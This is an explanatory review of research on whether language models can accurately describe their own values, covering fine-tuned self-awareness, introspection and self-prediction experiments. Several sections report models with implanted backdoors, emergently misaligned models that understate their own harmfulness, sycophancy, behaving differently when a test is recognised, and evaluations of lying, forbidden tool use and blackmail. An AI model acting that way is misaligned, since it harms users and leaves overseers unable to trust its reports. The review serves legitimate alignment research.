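Ruthenis's position requires the heuristics to have short, accurate descriptions. *Value Formation* derives this from the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the world is structured so that very different learners would arrive at the same concepts, such as trees or chess. If each heuristic is built around one of these concepts, a short description of it leaves out little.

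The position also requires the planner to improve faster than the heuristics multiply. The essay notes that a model whose weights no longer change has an advantage over people here. A person's old habits fade as new values take over, so the vain man may no longer have a fondness for silk to examine. Such a model keeps all its original heuristics, so it can undo a bad compilation and start again. But if an agent becomes superintelligent through more training, that training will also give it new heuristics to study.

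The critic saw an agent's values as a web of connections, with no planning part that could be separated from the social or aesthetic parts. On this view, a more intelligent agent could describe itself more accurately, but the description would get longer rather than crisper. The critic also doubted that the agent would want to write such a description. Someone who values time with their family won't first spend several years ranking every possible family life, and an agent that needs a successor could just copy itself.

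In a separate discussion, a shard theorist took the middle position that an agent's shards may well settle on something like a utility function, much as in the diamond story, but that the agent wouldn't waste computing power on strange situations it never expects to meet. That is sensible for the agent, but less so for a successor that will work somewhere else. Another participant worried that the shards might settle on a bad utility function, since individual shards need not be very smart.

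Ruthenis seems right that superintelligence would make the inference much easier, since a superintelligent agent could imagine far more cases and draw better conclusions from them. But *Value Formation* also allows that several different compiled goals may fit the same heuristics, so an agent that quickly found all of them would still have to choose among them. The company that has to check the agent's work may also be unable to do so. Ruthenis thought people would need decades to follow the reasoning by hand.

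Experiments could test some of this. Researchers could look for a mechanism that a network uses to plan in many unrelated tasks, and disable it. If planning failed in all of those tasks but the network kept its habits, that would support the idea of a separate planner. If they could damage planning about chess only by damaging the chess habits too, that would make the critic's view more plausible.

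The evidence is mixed on whether values have short descriptions. A short list could capture the overall ranking, which Trhlik and colleagues found to be stable across tasks, but not the exchange rates, which shifted with the task.

The dispute about superintelligence is mostly about whether models describe their values more accurately as they become more capable. Researchers could train the same disposition into a series of increasingly capable models and measure how much of it each one can describe, including the parts that show up only in rare situations. If Ruthenis is right, the errors will shrink towards zero. If they level off, or if each new model acquires undescribed habits as fast as it learns to describe the old ones, the difficulty will probably last. Researchers could also show copies of one model the same cases in different orders and ask each copy to write down its values. If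 the copies wrote conflicting descriptions, at least some of them would be wrong about the values they all share.

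## Experiments in which models correctly described dispositions they were trained to have

Researchers have already run simpler versions of these tests. They *fine-tune* a finished language model, which means training it briefly on additional examples. These examples all follow one unstated rule. The researchers then ask the model about itself in a new conversation, where it can't see the examples or its own earlier choices.

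Suppose every training example offers a choice between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $120, and the correct answer is always the gamble. Words like "risky" and "bold" never appear. If the model later calls itself a risk-taker, it can't be repeating a description from the examples. The researchers can also check whether the description is correct, because they chose the rule. Checking this is much harder when a model describes values that nobody gave it on purpose.

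A model's success on such a test is evidence against step 4 of the argument, the claim that an agent's self-knowledge is incomplete or wrong.

### Gamblers, careless programmers and a word game

Jan Betley and colleagues established the approach in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), in which they trained models to behave in particular ways and asked them to describe themselves. One model learned to gamble. Asked to describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this exchange. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on code with security holes, could say that the code it wrote was insecure. Betley and colleagues also used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get the other player to say a certain word without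 saying it first or letting the other player guess its goal.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these three experiments on openly available models, to find out how small a change would do. They left the original network alone and trained add-ons called *low-rank adapters*. Where the network multiplies its input *x* by a large matrix *W*, an adapter changes the result to

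(*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*) *x*,

where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and α sets the scale. With *r* = 1, *Ax* is a single number. The adapter can then only add more or less of one fixed column *B*, whatever the input. A network processes text in a series of steps called layers, and the smallest version of the experiment put one such adapter in one layer.

| Trained behavior | A question about it | Correct answers, rank-32 adapters in all layers | Correct answers, one rank-1 adapter in the best layer |
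|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 72% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | The same | 68% | 56% |

The tiny adapter did about as well as the large ones, except in the word game. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar for risk in the model Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning had mostly made the network add the same vector to its internal activity, regardless of the text. In a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely tied to this vector included "cautious", "lowering", several foreign words for reducing, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet". They hypothesize that the model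 already had a concept of caution, and that training pushed its activity towards that concept, changing both its choices and its answers about itself.

Bozoukov and colleagues also report that this kind of self-awareness is specific to its domain. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were close to perpendicular, and removing everything they shared made almost no difference to the self-descriptions. So fine-tuning doesn't seem to activate a general ability to describe oneself. The gambling vector also rarely led a model to describe its code as insecure, but this is weaker evidence because that description would be false for a model that had only learned to gamble.

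Models were much worse at describing a disposition that had a condition attached. Betley and colleagues had also trained models to have a *backdoor*, meaning that they gambled when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and otherwise played safe. When Wang, Engels and colleagues tried this on Gemma, it learned the behavior almost perfectly. But on questions about whether it had a backdoor, it scored lower than the untrained model and well below what Betley and colleagues had reported. If shard theory is even roughly right, this failure matters more than the perfect score for gambling, because most values would be active in some contexts and not in others.

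### Asking for numbers

One word is enough to answer the gambling question correctly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder task. They invented 100 characters who had to choose things, mostly with borrowed names. Macbeth was looking for a condo and Thor for a refrigerator. Each character cared about five attributes, and a computer drew the importance of each one at random between −100 and +100. (These *attribute weights* are preferences, and have nothing to do with the weights of the network.) A character always picked the option *o* with the higher score

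*U*(*o*) = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅,

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Because the draws were random, Macbeth might want a small, noisy condo with high ceilings, and common sense would be no help in guessing this. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per character and never saw any of the attribute weights.

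Fine-tuning is imperfect, so a model may not have learned exactly the preferences that the researchers intended. Plunkett and colleagues therefore gave it 50 new choices per character and fitted

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ*d*ᵢ)),

where *P*(A) is the probability of choosing option A and *d*ᵢ is how far A exceeds B on attribute *i*. If the model keeps taking the darker condo whenever its ceilings are higher, the best-fitting β for ceilings will be large and positive. These recovered weights are the model's operative values for this one kind of choice. They correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

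In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models two options but asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They asked ten times and averaged the answers. The comparison for one character might look like this, with invented numbers and the recovered weights rescaled to match.

| Attribute | Recovered weight | Reported weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
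| Floor area | −60 | +40 | −2,400 |
| Ceiling height | +80 | +60 | +4,800 |
| Natural light | +20 | −40 | −800 |
| Quiet | −80 | −80 | +6,400 |
| Walkability | +40 | +20 | +800 |

Both columns of weights average zero, so the correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

8,800 / √(18,400 × 13,600) ≈ 0.56.

This model's reported weights are right for ceilings, quiet and walkability, but have the wrong sign for light and floor area. For pairs of condos that differed at random, the reported and recovered weights would lead to the same choice about two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

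Over all 500 attributes, the fine-tuned models' answers correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' answers to the same questions correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. So the fine-tuned models had some knowledge of preferences that nobody had described to them, and weren't just reporting what most people want from a condo. Still, a correlation of 0.5 leaves much of the variation in the weights unexplained.

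Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. That is close to 0.80, the best figure they cite for people describing their own choices.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the experimenters had not instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a cereal, based on their existing ideas about those characters. Training on reports raised the correlation between reports and choices from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Common sense may explain much of the initial correlation, since a model's guess about what Jean Valjean likes can shape both its choice and its report. It explains the gain less easily, though the models may partly have learned to use the scale better.

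Developers could use this result to learn about values that a model picked up by accident, for which nobody has known answers to check its reports against. They could train the model to report preferences they do know, then ask it about the others. It is unclear how widely the skill would generalize, because Plunkett and colleagues tested it only on choices between options with a short list of attributes.

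The preferences also belonged to characters such as Macbeth rather than to the model itself. One model had 100 sets of preferences, and a name in the prompt selected which set applied. A model may know what it does as Macbeth without knowing what it does as the Assistant, its usual character. However, the method doesn't require characters, and the gambling experiments didn't use them.

### Accurate reports can lag behind the behavior

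A model can learn a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models from the open Qwen3 family on the same kind of choices and tested them at intervals. At checkpoint 1,000, the weights recovered from the largest model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the recovered weights at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, the first correlation had risen modestly to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83, although training never included any reports.

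The largest model has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion, learned to choose about equally well but never learned to describe their new preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation was clearly negative, so their reports were misleading. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation for this.

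They have better evidence about what changes when reports become accurate. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, they found the learned preferences five or six layers earlier at the later checkpoint. They suspect that the network's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, they retrained the 14-billion-parameter model, allowing changes only in the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate. When they allowed changes only in the later layers, the correlation was around zero or negative.

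The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In Gemma-4 models, reports either improved along with the choices or never became accurate, and accurate reports appeared only at 31 billion parameters. The early location also appeared in Gemma-4, so it seems to be the more robust finding.

The delay also largely disappeared when the Qwen model could reason in writing before it answered, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, at least in the one run Atkinson and colleagues examined. Perhaps the model used the reasoning to imagine a few choices and infer its disposition from them, much as Ruthenis's planner would. If so, a model writing a specification should have time to think, because it may be able to work out more about itself than a quick answer shows.

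Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of adapters that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each adapter, they estimated which parts mattered most for the choices and which mattered most for the reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate adapters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Accurate reports therefore seem to depend partly on the same components as the choices do. The two groups overlap, though, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model is wrong about itself. Nor does any of this settle whether the model looks inward, since its reports could also come from a stored self-description, a possibility that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

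### Models that turned out worse than their examples

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose a disposition and trained the model on examples that displayed it. Ordinary training is more like *emergent misalignment*, in which models that learn from a narrow set of bad examples sometimes become harmful in areas the examples didn't cover. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The models then gave harmful answers to questions about crime, health and minorities.

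The models also rated themselves worse after training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. The researchers had them choose between labels such as "good" and "evil", rate themselves on scales, and answer unrelated questions in one of two languages, each of which stood for a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the original models rated themselves close to 0. After training on wrong trivia answers, the models' average self-rating was 0.62, and the average harmfulness of their answers was 0.71. After training on insecure code, the figures were 0.36 and 0.39. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was 0.79.

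The self-ratings were less reliable when the models improved. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned the trivia models again, on correct answers to the same questions. Harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, but the self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers to each question, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between the two drops is large. The full-size model returned almost to normal, while the two smaller ones kept more of their bad behavior than their self-ratings suggested. An error like this would be a problem in a model that has to describe itself for a successor.

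A model trained on some kinds of bad data can give harmful answers and still say it resembles a well-behaved AI system. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad data, then showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports picked the bad system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the good one every time. Yet in ten tries per question, the security model gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the test questions, and the legal model to 92%. The three models that picked the good system did rate themselves a little more misaligned than the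 original model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

Weckauff and colleagues also showed the models one of their own answers next to an invented one and asked which they would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but smaller difference between kinds of data. The researchers don't know what causes it.

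These results seem to conflict with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, whose insecure-code model usually described its code as insecure. The two studies used different versions of Qwen and different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But a model may well be able to describe the habit shown in its training examples while missing much of how the same training changed the rest of its behavior. A specification would require knowledge of those other changes at least as much as knowledge of the habit.

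### How far this carries over to ordinary values

The models acquired all of these dispositions recently, through fine-tuning after the rest of their training, so the dispositions may stand out against everything the models learned before. The habit in the opening example, softening criticism for proud people, would have formed gradually, along with thousands of others. No experiment of this kind has a clean comparison of a model before and after it acquired such a habit.

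Most of the dispositions also had familiar names. If training works by pushing a model towards a concept it already has, as in the account of Wang, Engels and colleagues, then a model trained to be risk-seeking can easily name its disposition. Models did worse with less familiar behaviors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted behaviors such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters that had no special training in reporting these behaviors described them correctly less than 10% of the time. Larger models in that range did no better than smaller ones, although all of them are far less capable than current frontier models.

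Changing how a model behaves also doesn't always change how it describes itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal activity of four small models in various directions, then measured how the models gambled and how they answered questionnaires about risk. Directions based on descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none. Directions based on the models' own gambling choices changed the gambling in all 16 tests but barely affected the questionnaire answers. By combining the two kinds of direction, the researchers could make a model gamble more while describing itself as more cautious.

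That seems to contradict the Gemma result, where a vector learned from choices also changed the self-description. The examples may explain the difference. Gemma learned from many different scenarios, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues derived each direction from a single game, and it lost 93% of its effect in another game. A habit specific to one situation may never affect the concepts a model uses to describe itself. If so, models are least likely to mention the habits they acquire from a narrow part of their training.

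The questions also helped the models. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" identifies the topic and offers two answers. Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes and asked only for numbers. A model that writes a specification has to come up with the questions itself. The model in the opening example might well say yes if someone asked whether it checks for other copies before deleting a file. It left the habit out because nobody asked, and the company couldn't have asked without already knowing about it.

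## Whether an accurate self-report comes from looking inward

Suppose someone asks the model whether it checks for other copies before deleting a file, and it correctly answers yes. The answer may come from whatever in the network produces the habit. But it could also come from a blog post in the training data complaining that models of its kind are always looking for backups, from a check recorded earlier in the conversation, or from a guess based on what careful assistants tend to do.

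All four answers are accurate, so accuracy can't show where an answer came from. A stricter test is *causal dependence*, meaning that the report would change if the habit changed. A self-report that passes this test is *introspection* in the broad sense. The model that remembers the blog post fails, since it would keep saying yes after the company had trained the habit away. The model that rereads the conversation passes, because the habit led to the check and the check led to the answer. But anyone else could have read the same conversation, so many researchers also compare the model with an outside observer who has the same evidence. If the model is more accurate, it has *privileged access* to itself.

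### Naming one's own temperature

Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access, and they have argued it out over *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's writing is. The network gives each possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software around it picks that word with probability

exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 0, the model writes the favorite 98% of the time when *T* is 0.5 and 79% of the time when *T* is 1.5. Nothing in the prompt tells the model what *T* is.

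In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had Google's Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They don't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done that, and was probably imitating what human poets say.

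Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

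They also tested the reliability of the temperature reports by asking four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

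The second result is weaker than it looks, because neither the models nor the outside judges did better than chance. If no one can infer the temperature from a single sentence, the test can't show whether models have an advantage. A model could in principle have one, since it can compute the probability it gave each word that the software picked. But the first result is a problem even under the broad definition, because the reports depended on the temperature so loosely that one adjective in the prompt could override it.

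The stricter definition is more useful for a specification, because a company gains nothing by asking the model if an outsider can learn just as much from the same text.

### Models that predict their own behavior

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers could check the prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a separate conversation. They didn't let the models reason in writing, because a model could then write out its continuation and read the letter from it.

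Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

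The trained models also became much better at judging how likely they were to give other answers, even though each training example gave only their most likely answer. On one task, the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. An outside model trained on Llama's behavior still had an average error of 21.3 points.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by *self-simulation*, in which the network starts to compute the answer it would give and reads off the second letter without writing the answer down. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses, since a network can probably compute one word ahead of time but not a whole review. They did no better than always guessing the most common outcome when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or even the length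 of their own response.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict the other badly simply because they are dissimilar. They therefore compared models with very similar ones, such as versions of the same model that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

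Their study covered 21 open models and pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's own preference for sentence *S*₁ over *S*₂ is

Δ = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P* is the probability it gives to writing the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favored one answer. If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers should match its own Δ better than they match its twin's. They didn't. The match between a model's answers and its own Δ was also poor, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25, even though the models were good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by either method. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result. Song and colleagues conclude that a model answers questions about language from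 different knowledge than it uses to write.

If values worked the same way, a model's answers about honesty could be sensible and still have little to do with how honest it is. But the experiment isn't a perfect parallel, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model that answers from what it knows about English is doing what it was told. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also points out that the conclusion rests on null results. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and say that larger models might do better. They also didn't train their models to report on themselves, which Binder's models needed.

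Even trained models seem to lose their advantage over outside models when the question is about a tendency, which is much closer to a model's values than the second letter of a word is. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a form of sycophancy. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same data, was right 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behavior. The training improved their predictions, but it improved an outside model's predictions just as much.

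### Predicting a moral choice

A newer set of tests, Introspect-Bench, comes closer still to testing whether models know their own values, because one task asks them to predict what they would choose in an ethical dilemma. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave the tests to models that had no special training and told them to answer immediately. The models also had to predict a given word of their own response, work out which of five similar questions had led to one of their answers, and write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model could guess a secret word. Almost all the models scored above 90% on the last task, so it hardly separates them. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

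This comparison favors introspection more than Binder's does, because the outside models had not studied the model they were predicting. An average of several outside models is also easier to beat than the best of them or a nearly identical model.

In the dilemma task, a model first reasons its way through the dilemma ten times, which gives the probability *p* that it will choose each action. In separate conversations, it either predicts what it would decide after reasoning or gives a snap answer of its own. Naphade and colleagues measured how far each set of answers, *q*, was from *p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

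*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

which is zero when the two match. Suppose a model chooses to report a friend's fraud in eight of ten reasoned attempts. If its snap answers are split evenly, their divergence from *p* is about 0.19. If its predictions favor reporting by 70% to 30%, theirs is about 0.03.

In GPT 5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the snap answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have access to their long-term behavior. But there is a simpler possibility, which is that being asked for a prediction could have improved GPT 5.2's judgment about the dilemma without the model using any knowledge of itself. The researchers' own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, allows for this. When they asked Qwen for a prediction, one layer of the network drew on the text of the dilemma more evenly instead of concentrating on a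 few words, and they conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis. People, too, may think harder if asked what they would decide after sleeping on it.

Either way, the result suggests that a company wanting to know what its model would do on reflection should ask the model that question rather than ask for a quick opinion.

### Noticing an injected thought

An outside observer who sees only the text can't detect a state that leaves no trace in it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such states for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread. Adding this vector to the model's activity in a later conversation, a technique called *concept injection*, biases the model towards the subject of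 bread.

Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject thoughts into them, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to say it noticed a thought before it had written the injected word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own output. It also had to name the thought correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make the models say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making the models more likely to say yes to anything.

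In one failed trial, a model injected with the concept "ocean" denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The models also needed the hint about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, with 821 concepts. Depending on where in the network they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named the wrong one, its guess was "apple" three times in four. Llama 3.1 405B did somewhat worse, and its most common wrong guess was also "apple". If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should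 at least be related to it, but they were mostly just common, concrete, pleasant words.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is. They think a model gets the concept right mainly because the injection keeps pushing it towards that word. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, it named the concept far less often. Qwen could also be wrong about what was odd. When they asked instead whether it felt as though it had hands, it said yes 29% of the time with one of the settings that worked best.

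Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect an injection as such. They added trials in which they left the network unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both done fairly well at Lindsey's task, often called this an injected thought too. They may have done so only because they had no better option, so Singh and colleagues also let them answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Outsiders can't run this test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because it requires access to the network.

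A general sense that something is off could still be part of a broader ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained to report low-level signals in their own networks. The components that detect anomalies also helped these models report signals that arose without any injection. But most of the habits a specification should include don't feel odd to the model that has them, if anything can feel odd to a model. For example, there is no reason to expect a model that always softens its criticism to register the softening as an anomaly.

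### What survives the two conditions

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, and its report must come from a *second-order* representation, which is a representation of another of its internal states. For example, a sentence about bread makes a network represent bread. To meet the second condition, the network would also have to represent that it is representing bread.

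Some positive results don't meet even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues showed models a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own internal activity, and the models learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels about as well from the words alone. When they computed the labels in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their internal activity. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, made models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activity, so they couldn't succeed by changing what they wrote. The models showed no reliable control.

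Binder's result meets the first condition, because an outside model can't run Llama's network and so can't simulate Llama as Llama can. But self-simulation doesn't require anything second-order. If someone asks what you would say to "knock knock", you can imagine the joke and notice that you'd answer "who's there?" without examining your mind. Concept injection also meets the first condition, because the injection isn't visible in the text, but Singh and colleagues think it also falls short of the second. A circuit that produced "my activations were altered" whenever the network's activity got too strong would often be right, but it would be reacting to a threshold, much as a smoke alarm does, rather than examining itself.

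The condo preferences that Plunkett and colleagues studied meet the first condition only when the observer is limited to a single conversation. An observer who can watch the model choose between condos can infer its preferences.

The second condition seems to matter very little for an agent that wants to write down its values, though it bears on whether models have anything like human self-awareness. A specification only has to be right, and a correct prediction is equally useful whether it comes from self-simulation or inner observation. The first condition matters more. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable.

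### Passing states and standing values

Even if a model could identify every concept that researchers injected, that wouldn't show that it knows its values. An injected concept is active in the network when the researcher asks about it, but a value is a disposition and is inactive most of the time. Similarly, people can usually tell that they are angry, but they can't tell whether they are short-tempered by checking how they feel on a quiet afternoon, and their friends are often better judges of it.

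The model in the opening example is like the person on the quiet afternoon, because its habit of softening criticism may be inactive while it writes about its values. If so, the model would miss the habit even if it could report everything going on inside it at the time.

Self-simulation partly avoids this problem, because the model can imagine the proud author and predict its own response. But like Ruthenis's planner, it would have to think of the right cases and infer a general rule from them. Reviews of short stories are also fairly long, and Binder's models were bad at predicting long responses.

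Rare dispositions are harder still. Suppose a habit shows up in one task in a thousand, and the model simulates a thousand tasks. If it wrongly predicts the habit in just 2% of the other tasks, it will get about twenty false alarms and at most one true case. It couldn't tell them apart without doing the tasks.

The experiments on standing dispositions are therefore the most relevant, and they give the least support to privileged access. Models can learn to report their preferences between condos and to predict their own sycophancy. But someone who watched a model choose could also work out its preferences, and GPT-4o was at least as good at predicting Llama's sycophancy as Llama was.

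### When the source of a report matters

An AI system can often write down its values without privileged access to them, because it can study its own record. If it reads a thousand of its old reviews and finds that it is more lenient with proud authors, it can write this down, and the specification will be as good as one based on flawless introspection. It may be better, since other people can check the finding against the same reviews. Another model could also read the reviews, which would avoid relying on the system's opinion of itself.

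The source of a self-report does matter if the model has recently changed. A model that remembers a description of itself, or infers its values from old conversations, will describe the model it used to be. In one of Binder's experiments, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its behavior on other prompts, but the researchers gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Its self-reports therefore followed the change, as causal dependence requires, but they were still wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

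Whether a model can look inward also matters when there is no record of how it behaves in a situation. A model that has never discovered a crime by the company that runs it has no past conduct for anyone to consult, yet a specification for its successor ought to cover what it would do. The company could stage a crime and watch, which is more reliable than asking as long as the model believes the crime is real. If the model can tell that it is a test, it may behave differently, and then it would be useful if the model could predict its response to a real crime. But that response could involve a long series of decisions, and Binder's models couldn't predict even the length of their next answer.

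## What models say about themselves when simply asked

The company could just ask the model what it would do, rather than stage a crime to find out. Most people who want to know how a model behaves ask it, without fine-tuning it or looking inside the network, and they get a fluent answer.

When asked about its values, a model may give an answer that is correct only because it fits most AI assistants. A specification based on such answers would describe what the model shares with other assistants and leave out what makes it different, such as a habit of checking for copies before deleting a file.

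### Self-descriptions as predictions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' self-descriptions are specific to them. They measured behavior on nine evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- giving in when a user disputes a correct answer
- accuracy on exam questions
- picking an answer the model thinks is wrong because it earns more points
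- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passing such customers on to a human
- blackmail and similar acts when the model's goals are under threat

The study covered six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of the last three counts as two entries, one with reasoning and one without, for a total of twelve.

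Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a behavior under several conditions. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

The test of giving in to users uses exam subjects as its conditions. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on a different option, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. In the paper's worked example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would change its answer 0% of the time in every subject, so its self-reports didn't indicate where it gives in more often. For one subject, it also predicted 0% when the question was about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you".

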